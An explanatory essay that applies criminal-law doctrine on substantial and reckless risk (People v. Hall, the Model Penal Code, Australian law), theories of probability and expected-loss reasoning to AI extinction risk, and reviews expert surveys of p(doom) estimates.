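# Judging whether a risk is substantial when its probability is deeply uncertain

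## When a risk counts as substantial, and why an unknown probability makes it hard to say

Drivers, surgeons, builders and drug makers all expose other people to risks. Law and ordinary morality permit most of this, but not imposing a substantial risk on others without good reason. A risk is substantial if the combined likelihood and severity of the harm are great enough that taking the risk needs a justification. People can usually estimate roughly how likely a speeding car or a faulty heater is to cause harm, but they cannot do this for some new technologies. Artificial intelligence is an extreme case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI's dangers, lists named experts whose estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, or does something comparably bad, range from under 0.01% to 99.9%.

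In a simplified version of the problem, a developer asks three advisers for the chance that a planned system will cause human extinction. An engineer puts it at 0.01%, a forecaster at 5% and a safety researcher at 90%. All three are competent and honest, and the developer does not know who is right. If the safety researcher is right, the risk is plainly substantial, and most people would say the same at 5%. If the engineer is right, the answer depends on how small the chance of something this bad has to be before it stops mattering.

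### Likelihood, magnitude and purpose

Part of the difficulty is that "risk" has several meanings. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates four: an unwanted event that may happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. Two people who agree on every fact could call a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a city "a small risk" and "an enormous risk" if the first means only the probability and the second means the probability multiplied by the consequences.

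When judges decide whether a risk is substantial, they consider the likelihood and magnitude of the harm together. In *People v. Hall* (2000), a reckless manslaughter case, the Colorado Supreme Court gave the example of someone who points a revolver with one bullet in it at another person's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is at most one in six, but the risk is substantial because the harm is death. The court added that a fairly high chance of a very minor harm is probably not a substantial risk.

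Whether a risk is substantial is a separate question from whether it is unjustifiable. A risk is unjustifiable if the purpose and expected benefit of the act do not warrant it. The same court gave the example of a surgeon whose operation has a 75% chance of killing a patient who will certainly die without it. The risk is substantial, but the surgeon is right to take it. Likewise, the chance that the planned AI system will cure diseases is a reason to run the risk, but it does not make the risk smaller.

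Lawyers disagree about how cleanly the two tests can be separated. Simons (2022), in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, an essay first printed in 2003, sets out several options. A risk might count as substantial above a fixed probability, say 5%, whatever the harm. Or the threshold might fall as the harm gets worse, so that 1% is enough for a death while an injury needs 10%. The threshold might even depend on how poor the excuse is, so that a tiny chance of killing someone would be enough for a man who drag-races for fun in a parking lot he reasonably thinks is abandoned. Simons offers these percentages only as illustrations, but they matter a good deal to the developer. With a fixed 5% threshold, the forecaster's estimate is exactly at the threshold and the engineer's is far below it. With a sliding scale, the threshold for extinction must be lower than the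 threshold for one death, but it is hard to say how much lower. If it fell in strict proportion to the number of deaths, 1% for one person would become about one in 800 billion for eight billion people, and nobody could show that a planned system's risk is below that.

The vagueness may be deliberate. Australian federal law also uses the phrase "substantial risk", for offences ranging from the most trivial to murder. Commentary from the Attorney-General's Department suggests that the drafters chose the phrase for its "irreducible indeterminacy of meaning".

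### Four things "the probability" may mean

Even if everyone agreed on a threshold of 1%, the developer would still need to know which probability to compare with it. Alan Hájek's *Interpretations of Probability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) distinguishes three main concepts: a physical property of things, such as the tendency of a radium atom to decay; a person's degree of confidence; and the support that evidence gives to a claim. Policy debates add a fourth, the pooled view of a group of experts.

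For a fair die, all of these meanings of probability give the same number. A six turns up in about a sixth of a long run of throws, anyone who knows the die is fair will be one-sixth confident of a six, the evidence supports that figure, and a panel of experts would all agree on it. So nobody needs to ask which probability is meant. For the developer's three estimates, the meanings no longer coincide, and each leaves something different unknown.

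If the probability is a physical frequency, it is how often systems of this kind cause extinction. The advisers have no cases to count, and it is also unclear what "this kind" is. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 statement of this second difficulty, which he called the problem of the reference class. One event belongs to many classes, and each class may yield a different probability. People have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of these comparisons shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. No earlier AI system has ended humanity, but that record is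 not a much better guide if the new system is far more capable.

If "the probability" means the developer's own degree of belief, the estimates only describe what three other people believe. The developer may come to believe the engineer, and its probability is then 0.01%. That might matter to a court deciding what the developer was aware of. It is a less satisfactory measure of the danger to everyone else, because the developer has a financial incentive to find the engineer persuasive.

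An evidence-relative probability avoids that weakness. It is the likelihood of an outcome given a stated body of evidence, whatever anyone believes, so wishful thinking cannot lower it. If the plans, the test results and the record of earlier systems support a single number, then at least two of the advisers have misjudged that evidence. The three numbers alone do not show which advisers are wrong, so the developer would have to examine their reasons, and it might find that the evidence supports no single number.

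Pooling the three estimates gives a different number depending on the formula. The plain average of 0.01%, 5% and 90% is about 32%, and the median is 5%. Some forecasters prefer to convert each probability into odds, multiply the odds together, take the cube root and convert the result back into a probability, which gives about 3.5%. If the engineer had written 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the average would hardly change, but the odds method would give less than 1%, which is below the agreed threshold. The choice of formula can therefore determine whether the risk meets the threshold, and the advisers' knowledge of AI doesn't help the developer choose one. A pooled figure can also hide the disagreement that matters most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgments of 272 experts. The median scores for expected harm were close together, but the experts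 disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

The advisers may also be answering different questions. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an extinction estimate is informative when its time horizon, its evidence, its assumptions about deployment and the outcome it covers are all clear. The engineer may mean extinction within a year of launch, while the safety researcher may mean extinction by 2100 caused by this system or its successors. In that case they might not disagree at all. The developer should settle the definitions first because doing so takes little effort, though their estimates might still differ.

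### A die, a new drug and a technology without precedent

A new drug is one of many cases between the die and the AI system. Nobody knows at the outset how often it will damage the liver. But as Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation*, doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and how it harms the patient. Trials can put bounds on the rate. If 3,000 volunteers take the drug and none suffers liver failure, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. The estimate narrows as more patients take the drug.

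Carpenter and colleagues argue that with advanced AI, analysts cannot even list the events that need probabilities, because many of the possible harms have never happened and nobody has thought of them yet. There is also no equivalent of the trial, since a developer cannot release the system 3,000 times and count how often it causes extinction.

It is sometimes possible to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from how frequency falls as the energy of impact rises. But an asteroid strike is a purely physical process, whereas AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and there is no comparable theory of either. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock is more optimistic about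 estimating the chances of unusual events. He thinks even a country's exit from the eurozone, which had never happened, belongs to usable reference classes such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction by AI is much further from anything on record. Their objection seems right about precise figures, but it is a weaker reason for ignoring the advisers altogether, since a developer who builds the system is already acting as if the chance were low enough.

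### Deep uncertainty, ambiguity and imprecise probability

Deep uncertainty is the broadest of several terms researchers use for not knowing a probability. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, apply it where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how things work, the probabilities to put into the model, or how to value the outcomes. Parents choosing a language for their child to learn, with a career thirty years off in mind, face all three problems. They do not know which economies will matter or whether machines will do the translating, they have no sensible odds to put on either, and they may not agree on what a good career is. The developer's advisers disagree mainly about models and probabilities. There is less dispute over whether extinction would be bad, although people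 differ over how much worse it is than eight billion separate deaths.

Ambiguity is narrower and means uncertainty about the probability itself. A commuter who knows from experience that the usual bus is late one day in ten faces an ordinary risk. If a new line opens and the commuter has no idea how often it runs late, taking it is an ambiguous choice.

An imprecise probability represents such a state of mind. A host who puts the chance that a friend will come to dinner between 60% and 80%, but sees no reason to pick a point in between, has an imprecise degree of belief. Formally, a set of probability functions, called the credal set, replaces a single one. Seamus Bradley, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), compares the set to a committee whose members each have an exact opinion and together represent what one person believes. The case for using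 sets is that exact numbers are often more precise than the beliefs they represent. Bradley asks why someone's degree of belief that the world will warm by more than four degrees by 2080 should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adds the practical reason that a range can express how little an assessor knows, which frequencies in a sample cannot do.

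The developer has something close to a real committee, so it might adopt the whole range from 0.01% to 90% as its own belief. This would be honest but nearly useless for judging whether the risk exceeds a threshold of 1%, which lies inside the range. The range also does not show whether it is wide because there is too little evidence or because plenty of evidence points in opposite directions, and these problems call for different remedies.

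### Multiplying the chance by the harm

One way out is to stop looking for a threshold and calculate the expected loss. Let *E* be the catastrophe and *L* the loss, and suppose there is no loss unless *E* happens. Then

E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E],

or in words, the expected loss is the probability of the catastrophe times the average loss if it occurs. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, works through the example of a one-in-a-million chance that an AI system kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000. Few people would accept 8,000 deaths as the price of a single product.

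The engineer's estimate is a hundred times higher, which gives 800,000 expected deaths. The forecaster's gives 400 million and the safety researcher's gives 7.2 billion. If expected deaths alone determine whether a risk is substantial, this one is substantial on every estimate, and the developer does not need to find out who is right.

Many people, including Häggström, hesitate to accept this. The calculation multiplies a very small probability by a very large harm, much as Blaise Pascal argued that even a slight chance of infinite reward makes it wise to believe in God. Decision theorists still disagree about whether such products are a sound guide. Taken literally, they can forbid almost anything. Häggström supposes that crossing a street has a chance greater than one in 10^30 of setting off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, yet people still cross streets. The result also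 depends heavily on which harms are counted. Including the 10^16 people who might live on Earth in future, a conservative figure from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, raises the expected deaths from 8,000 to 10 billion. Häggström would still give the 8,000 very serious weight, but will not declare the act forbidden on that basis alone.

A more mundane problem is that the formula, though correct, doesn't help us choose the numbers to put into it. An engineer who puts the risk from an unprecedented system at 0.01% may mean little more than "almost certainly not", and might as easily have said one in a billion. That would reduce the expected toll from 800,000 people to eight, even though no one had learned anything new. The multiplication is more useful for a drug, because a trial can rule out some values.

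So the developer still has three questions to answer. The first is whether to use its own probability, its advisers', or the one the evidence supports. The second is how to act when the probability is a range that includes the threshold, since using the top, middle or bottom of the range may lead to opposite decisions. The third is who bears the burden of proof when nobody knows the probability. Häggström places it on developers, who he thinks should have to show before release that the risk is small. Drug makers already work under a similar rule, but most software isn't subject to one.

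## A fatal ski collision: whose estimate of the risk counts in criminal law

To decide whether someone took too great a risk with another person's life, a criminal court must settle whose estimate of the risk to use. One example is the case of Nathan Hall, a lift operator at the Vail ski resort in Colorado. On the last day of the 1997 season, Hall finished his shift and skied towards the base of the mountain. He went straight down a steep, bumpy slope with his weight back, his ski tips in the air and his arms out for balance. A local judge on the same slope, an expert skier, estimated Hall's speed at about three times his own. Hall flew off a knoll, saw people below him and could not stop. He hit Allen Cobb, who was crossing the slope, fracturing the thickest part of Cobb's skull and killing him.

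### Why a substantial risk can be an unlikely one

Prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter, but the county court dismissed the charge before trial and the district court agreed. The district court reasoned that a risk of death is substantial only if death is "at least more likely than not", and that skiing too fast for the conditions hardly ever kills anyone. A detective with eleven years' experience in the county knew of only two other fatal collisions between skiers on the mountain.

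In 2000 the Colorado Supreme Court reversed this decision and sent Hall to trial, without saying whether he was guilty. Its examples of the revolver and the surgeon show the flaw in the lower court's test. With a threshold of 50%, the surgeon's operation would be a substantial risk, but a single pull of the revolver's trigger would not. Unlike the surgeon, Hall took the risk only for his own enjoyment.

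The court conceded that Hall's chance of killing someone was "probably slight", and it gave no figure. It still found the risk serious enough for a jury to consider, partly because the harm was death and partly because it looked at the danger of Hall's specific conduct, which it refused to describe as merely "skiing too fast". It cited a Connecticut case in which a man had installed a heater. That is usually safe, but he had wired a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit and left out a part that should have secured the connection.

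This partly answers the reference class problem. Under it, a jury should prefer the narrower class, people who ski as Hall did, to the class of all skiers. But nobody had counted those people, so the jury would have to judge the danger without statistics. It is also unclear how far to narrow the class. If the description includes Hall's exact line and Cobb's exact position, the collision becomes certain.

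### A definition without a number

Colorado took its definition of recklessness from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have followed. Under the Code, a person is reckless if he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The jury considers the nature and purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the person knew about, and disregarding the risk must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. The definition sets no minimum percentage for the probability of death or any other harm.

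Recklessness also requires awareness of the risk. Someone who fails to notice a risk of the same size may be guilty of criminal negligence, which in Colorado is a lesser felony if the victim dies. The Colorado Supreme Court said that a person who is unaware of a risk is not reckless, even if any reasonable person would have noticed it. A jury can still infer awareness from someone's background. Hall had been one of the best racers on his high-school team, and his coach had taught him to ski under control, so a jury could reasonably conclude that he knew what might happen.

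Australian federal law has a similar structure. *5.4 Recklessness*, the official guide to that law from the Attorney-General's Department, separates the size of the risk from what the defendant noticed. A risk is substantial if a reasonable observer would have thought so at the time, and this observer may have more information and better judgement than the defendant. To be reckless, the defendant must also have been aware of the risk. A motorist who absent-mindedly lights a cigarette while filling the car with petrol is therefore at most negligent.

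The threshold is below 50%, which is the only fairly certain point the guide offers about it. Courts in the state of Victoria for a time required harm to be more likely than not, but they gave this up when they had to apply it to Russian roulette. At the other extreme, according to one textbook, any risk above a "bare logical possibility" is substantial if the conduct has no social value. This leaves much room for disagreement about AI and makes the choice of whose probability to use more important.

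### Five answers to whose probability counts

Quantum effects aside, a probability based on all the facts is always 0 or 1. *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* (Johnson 2011) illustrates this with a Pennsylvania case. A man named Malone put one bullet in a five-chamber revolver, aimed it at his friend and pulled the trigger three times, killing him. The court put the chance of this at 60% or more, which is right for someone who does not know where the bullet is, because the chance of surviving all three pulls is 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, or 40%. But the bullet was in the third chamber, and anyone who knew that would have put the probability of death at 0 for each of the first two pulls and 1 for the third. The same is true of ski slopes and house fires. We can get intermediate probabilities by leaving some facts out, but then we need a reason for leaving out those facts and not others.

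Judging risk by all the facts also makes guilt depend on luck. *The Reasonableness in Recklessness* (Stark, 2019) discusses Parker, an English lodger who set fire to a sofa hoping that the council would rehouse his landlady. The neighbours in the adjoining house turned out to be away, and Parker argued that he had therefore endangered nobody. Stark imagines a second arsonist who does the same thing with the same beliefs while the neighbours are at home. It is hard to see why only the second deserves blame. By Parker's standard, no AI system so far has carried any risk of extinction, however carelessly its makers behaved.

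In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, with Stephen Morse, argue that if complete information leaves no risks, the only non-arbitrary measure of risk is the actor's own belief. On their view, people are culpable when the risks they think they are imposing outweigh their reasons for imposing them. The three would also drop the requirement that the risk be substantial, since even a tiny risk is wrong if someone imposes it for a bad enough reason.

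Simons points out in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, a 2010 review of the book, that if a defendant's own estimate of the risk is the one that counts, a man who speeds round a blind bend, overconfident that he can stop in time, would go unpunished. Johnson adds that people's beliefs often conflict. He imagines a driver who overtakes on a blind bend and thinks the chance of meeting another car is remote. She also knows that she usually meets about twenty cars on this ten-minute drive, and that she will need twenty seconds in the wrong lane. If the cars arrive at random, her chance of meeting at least one is about 49%, so it is not clear which of her beliefs a jury should use.

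Defenders of the belief view answer that the jury should use her estimate of the outcome and ignore the beliefs behind it. They can also say that the view is less lenient than it looks, because the actor's belief determines the size of the risk but not whether the reasons for taking it were good enough. A man who thinks he has a 20% chance of killing a pedestrian, and considers that acceptable in order to arrive on time, is still culpable. However, the view excuses people who are too optimistic about the risk, and it may reward those who avoid thinking about danger.

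A court could instead ask what a reasonable person would have estimated, but it is hard to decide what that person would know. Johnson mentions Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose two Presa Canario dogs killed a neighbour. A survey could show what most people know about the breed, but this would have little bearing on whether Knoller acted wrongly. There is no agreed answer to what people ought to know about it.

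The philosopher John Oberdiek avoids this problem in a way that Stark finds attractive. He uses the highest probability of harm that a reasonable person would have estimated from the evidence available to the actor. Only the reasoning is hypothetical, so there is no need to invent what the reasonable person knows. The result is close to an evidence-relative probability. This approach works best when reasonable people would draw similar conclusions from the same evidence, which is plausible for dangerous dogs but much less so for advanced AI.

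Johnson proposes judging the risk by what the actor knew. He takes this test from the words "circumstances known to him" in the Model Penal Code, which go back to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. Unlike belief, knowledge has to be true and well founded. The jury therefore sets aside the actor's false beliefs and own estimate of the danger, and works out how likely the harm was given everything the actor knew.

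This may seem too lenient on the ignorant. In 1884 Holmes upheld the conviction of a doctor named Pierce, who had killed a patient by keeping her in kerosene-soaked flannels for three days. Pierce said he did not know kerosene was poisonous when used this way. Johnson replies that Pierce may well have known that kerosene is a fuel and a solvent, and that many such substances are poisonous, and these facts already make harm more likely. Even if Pierce knew almost nothing about kerosene, he could have consulted a medical book first. Doing so would have kept the benefits of the treatment and avoided the danger, so those benefits could not justify proceeding without checking.

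A subtler objection is that the result still depends partly on luck. Suppose two mothers each leave a gun within reach of their children, with equally good reasons for thinking it is broken, and only one of them is right. The mother who is right knows that her gun is broken, so the jury treats this as certain. The other has only her evidence, which in Johnson's example makes it 90% likely that her gun is broken. Johnson accepts this unfairness in exchange for a test that juries can use. Stark objects, more practically, that it is often hard to establish which of a person's beliefs were true. This seems a serious problem for AI, because a developer's most important beliefs about how a system will behave may be ones nobody can check.

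Stark prefers to keep the actor's belief but require it to be reasonable. In one of his examples, a law professor takes his children to a conference in Tel Aviv, wrongly thinking that violence reported in the region threatens the city, when all of it is in Ramallah. If belief alone counts, he has recklessly endangered his children. For Stark, that depends on whether his mistake was reasonable. Critics may say that "reasonable" is too vague to decide criminal cases. Stark answers that vagueness matters less when it can only help the defendant, and that his test convicts nobody whom Alexander and Ferzan would acquit. But this also means that the test does nothing about overconfidence. Someone who unreasonably underestimates a risk is, in Stark's view, at most negligent.

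### An optimistic developer

Suppose an AI developer sincerely believes its planned system has a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction, but knows that colleagues it respects put the chance at 10%. Suppose also that the threshold for a substantial risk is 1%.

| Whose probability | Chance of extinction | What follows with a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 0 or 100% | Nobody can tell in advance |
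| The actor's own belief (Alexander, Ferzan and Morse) | 0.1% | Below the threshold, though these authors would ask only whether the developer's reasons justify a 0.1% risk |
| A reasonable person's estimate | At least 10% on Oberdiek's test, if the colleagues are reasonable and have the same evidence | The risk is substantial, and a developer that failed to see this may be negligent |
| What the actor knew (Johnson) | Whatever the known facts support, including the fact that colleagues say 10% | The risk is probably substantial, but recklessness also requires awareness |
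| Reasonable belief (Stark) | 0.1% | Not reckless, but perhaps negligent if 0.1% is unreasonably low |

Johnson's test is less favourable to the developer than it may look, because the jury must still count the colleagues' estimate. The developer does not know that the chance is 10%, but it does know that its colleagues say so. Johnson reasons the same way about a driver whose broken speedometer reads 80 miles an hour when the car is doing 50. The driver knows what the dial reads, and the reading is evidence that he is driving dangerously. If the jury takes a weighted average of the two estimates, a weight of one-eleventh on the colleagues' figure is enough to bring the result up to 1%, and equal weights give about 5%. How much weight dissenting experts deserve is a difficult question, but the developer would need a strong reason to give them almost none.

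Sincere optimism can therefore excuse the developer from a charge of recklessly imposing a 10% risk. It does not reduce the risk, and it is no defence to negligence. A jury also does not have to believe that the optimism was sincere. A developer's internal risk assessments might suggest that it took the higher figure more seriously than it admitted, just as Hall's training suggested that he understood the danger.

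Another doctrine covers people who deliberately avoid finding out. Simons discusses a courier who thinks there is a 1% chance that his suitcase contains illegal drugs, and doesn't look because he wants to stay in the gang and keep earning. The law may treat him as if he knew. A developer would be in a similar moral position if it skipped a safety test because it feared the result, though it's less clear that the legal doctrine would apply.

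The difference between the estimates matters only if the threshold for a substantial risk lies between 0.1% and 10%. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people is eight million expected deaths. If that chance is substantial when everyone's life is at stake, the developer is aware of a substantial risk by its own estimate, and it doesn't matter that it is more optimistic than the colleagues who estimate 10%. It would then have to argue that the risk was justified. Such a low threshold seems the more natural reading of Hall's case, where a slight chance of a single death was enough to require a trial.

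The five views also answer somewhat different questions. How much danger the developer is imposing on other people should not depend on how confident the developer feels, so a test based on its evidence or knowledge is better suited to that question. The developer's beliefs matter more when we are deciding whether to punish.

### How ordinary people judge risks

Juries apply these standards, so it is worth asking how people without legal training think about them. Jaeger, in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, a 2025 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, reports five experiments with 1,046 American adults. They concerned civil negligence and not recklessness. Jaeger wanted to see whether people follow a rule that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which it is negligent to omit a precaution if

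B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm that it would remove and L is the size of the loss.

In the first experiment, 214 people read about a farmer who chose the cheaper of two methods and caused a landslide that destroyed a neighbour's barn. Each person read one version of the story, in which the safer method cost either $6 or $100,000 more, the chance of a landslide was 0.2% or 20%, and the barn was worth $4,000 or $400,000. Participants then rated from 1 to 8 how strongly they agreed that the farmer had been negligent.

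The average rating was 5.9 when the safer method was cheap and 4.3 when it was expensive. Raising the probability of harm from 0.2% to 20% increased the rating from 4.7 to 5.6, but making the barn a hundred times more valuable had almost no effect (5.1 against 5.2). Still, 44% of participants called the farmer negligent even when he would have had to spend $100,000 to remove a 20% chance of losing a $4,000 barn, an expected loss of $800. People seem to object to a high probability of harm even when preventing it would be wasteful. Participants did not appear to realise this, since they reported giving the three factors roughly equal weight.

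The second experiment was about a man who built a cricket field beside a public park without safety netting, which would have cost either $4 or $14,400. The chance of a ball hitting someone within three years was 1% or 40%, and the expected injury was worth $600 or $24,000 in compensation. Among 199 people, cost and probability again affected the ratings, and so did the severity of the injury, which had no effect in the other four experiments. Probability still had extra influence in the final experiment, where Jaeger told participants what a cost-benefit comparison recommended, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain this.

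If jurors think about extinction in the same way, they may be less troubled by a small chance of it than the expected number of deaths would suggest. This inference calls for caution, because the largest loss in the first experiment was a barn, and people who see only one case may have little sense of whether a loss is large. An earlier experiment by Marylie Karlovac and John Darley, with 236 students in 1988, did find that more severe expected harm made people harsher, at least when the defendant had taken few or moderate precautions. Jaeger's participants also knew the exact probabilities and were not asked to judge a defendant whose advisers disagreed about the risk by a factor of a hundred.

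*Punishing Risk* (Mott, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Columbia University, reports ten studies. Four found that people distinguish between the terms the law uses for unintended risks. In another four, people gave different punishments for different levels of risk, whether or not any harm followed. Their judgements depended on what they inferred about the risk-taker's values and awareness of the risk. The last two studies, on attempted and completed economic crimes, used a nationally representative sample of around 5,400 US residents. Punishment reflected the chance that the crime would succeed, as well as the intended loss, the harm done and how dangerous the offender seemed.

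These findings fit the law, which treats the size of a risk separately from the defendant's awareness of it. They also suggest that few people would accept Parker's argument that he did nothing wrong because the neighbours were out. They do not show whether people are right to judge in this way, or how a jury would judge a sincere optimist who had heard the warnings.

### Company leaders' warnings in court

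A recent lawsuit raises the question of awareness. On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), they want the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models, and they cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

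Such statements could be valuable evidence in a criminal case. The Colorado Supreme Court noted that, without an admission, prosecutors can prove awareness only indirectly, for example from training and experience. An executive who has publicly warned that AI might kill everyone would struggle to claim the possibility had never occurred to them. Under Johnson's test, the warnings could also count against other companies, because each knows what its competitors' leaders have said.

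But a leader who warns that something "could" happen might put the chance at one in a million or at one in ten. The warning may also concern the technology in general, or what other companies might do with it, whereas Hall's case depended on how dangerous his specific conduct was. A prosecutor would have to connect the warning to a particular system and to what the company knew when it built that system. The company could then reply that its work was justified, perhaps because it expected to build the technology more safely than its rivals would.

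The San Francisco court could rule for either side without deciding whether any company consciously disregarded a substantial risk. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices rather than the criminal law of recklessness, and they are asking the court to stop future work, not to punish past conduct.

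## Surveys of AI extinction risk: how far apart the estimates are

Experts' estimates of extinction risk matter if a jury should consider what a developer knew about other experts' opinions. A typical AI researcher puts the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad at about 5%. Forecasters with strong records on ordinary questions tend to put it below 1%, while leading figures in AI safety tend to put it at about 25%. People call such an estimate a p(doom), but surveys define doom differently and some set no time limit.

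### What AI researchers said in 2023

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues to take a survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. For one question, respondents assumed that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

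Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the wording. The basic version asked for the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and 47% of those asked gave at least 10%. Another version specified that the cause was human inability to control advanced AI. Its median was 10%, and 51% of those asked gave at least 10%. The third version added a limit of 100 years to the basic one. Its median was 5%, and 41% of those asked gave at least 10%.

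These answers are not quite coherent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could end humanity, so it can't be more likely than the outcome in the basic version of the question, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. The discrepancy is smaller than it looks, because people favour round numbers. The share answering 10% or more was 47% for the basic version and 51% for the version about losing control, and that small difference moved the median from 5% to 10%.

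A more common complaint is about who replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist perspective. About 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In the worst case, where everyone who ignored the invitation would have given less than 5%, the share among all the researchers contacted would be about 9%.

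AI Impacts has some good evidence against such extreme response bias. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and tended to give higher estimates, which would have lowered the results. The low response rate still leaves room for error, but the 5% median probably did not result from a campaign by worried researchers.

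### Surveys of other groups

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked the attendees, most of them leaders in that field or in AI safety, for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave at least 70%.

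The question did not mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Others distinguished extinction from permanent disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be bad in itself. The respondents had also already decided to spend their careers on these dangers. They may know the arguments better than most AI researchers do, but they have read many of the same things and influenced one another, so 59 of them provide less independent evidence than 59 strangers would.

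A survey can also find little concern about extinction because it asks a different question. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. The team's article, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers "our survey suggests not". AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%. The results are compatible with the 5% median, since someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of those asked thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

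More recent surveys have asked what people want done. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which rate of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose slower while 39% chose faster. Opinion may have shifted, although the questions and samples differ. Someone might also favour a slowdown because of unemployment or cyberattacks, so we can't infer a p(doom) from this preference.

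*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, comes closer to addressing whether the risk is substantial. It surveyed national security leaders, and 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. These respondents could reach that judgment without agreeing on the probability or the limit.

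### Forecasters who argued for weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, has twice tested whether experts would agree if they had time to hear one another's reasons. In its 2022 tournament, 88 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records on ordinary political and economic questions, joined specialists in AI and other global dangers. They exchanged arguments for months and estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report median estimates of 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risk, and 4.75% for general experts on existential risk.

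Individual answers varied much more than these medians. Seven people answered exactly zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%.

The institute then ran a smaller exercise in 2023, which it described the next year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI held discussions with 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end.

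The two groups' estimates were much closer for the distant future. For a wider class of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI will become dangerous and whether people will have time to respond. These sceptics do not think that advanced AI is safe, and might raise their estimates considerably if AI progressed faster than they expected.

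*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's newest panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outperform any human software engineer and develop new cancer cures, and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader replied that this summary misreports the experts' answers. Even if the figures are accurate, they estimate how likely the technology is to arrive, and estimating the chance of extinction from them requires a further judgement.

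| Who answered | When | Outcome and time limit | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming machines outdo humans at every task; no limit | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI; no limit | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same, through loss of control; no limit | 10% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% |
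| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
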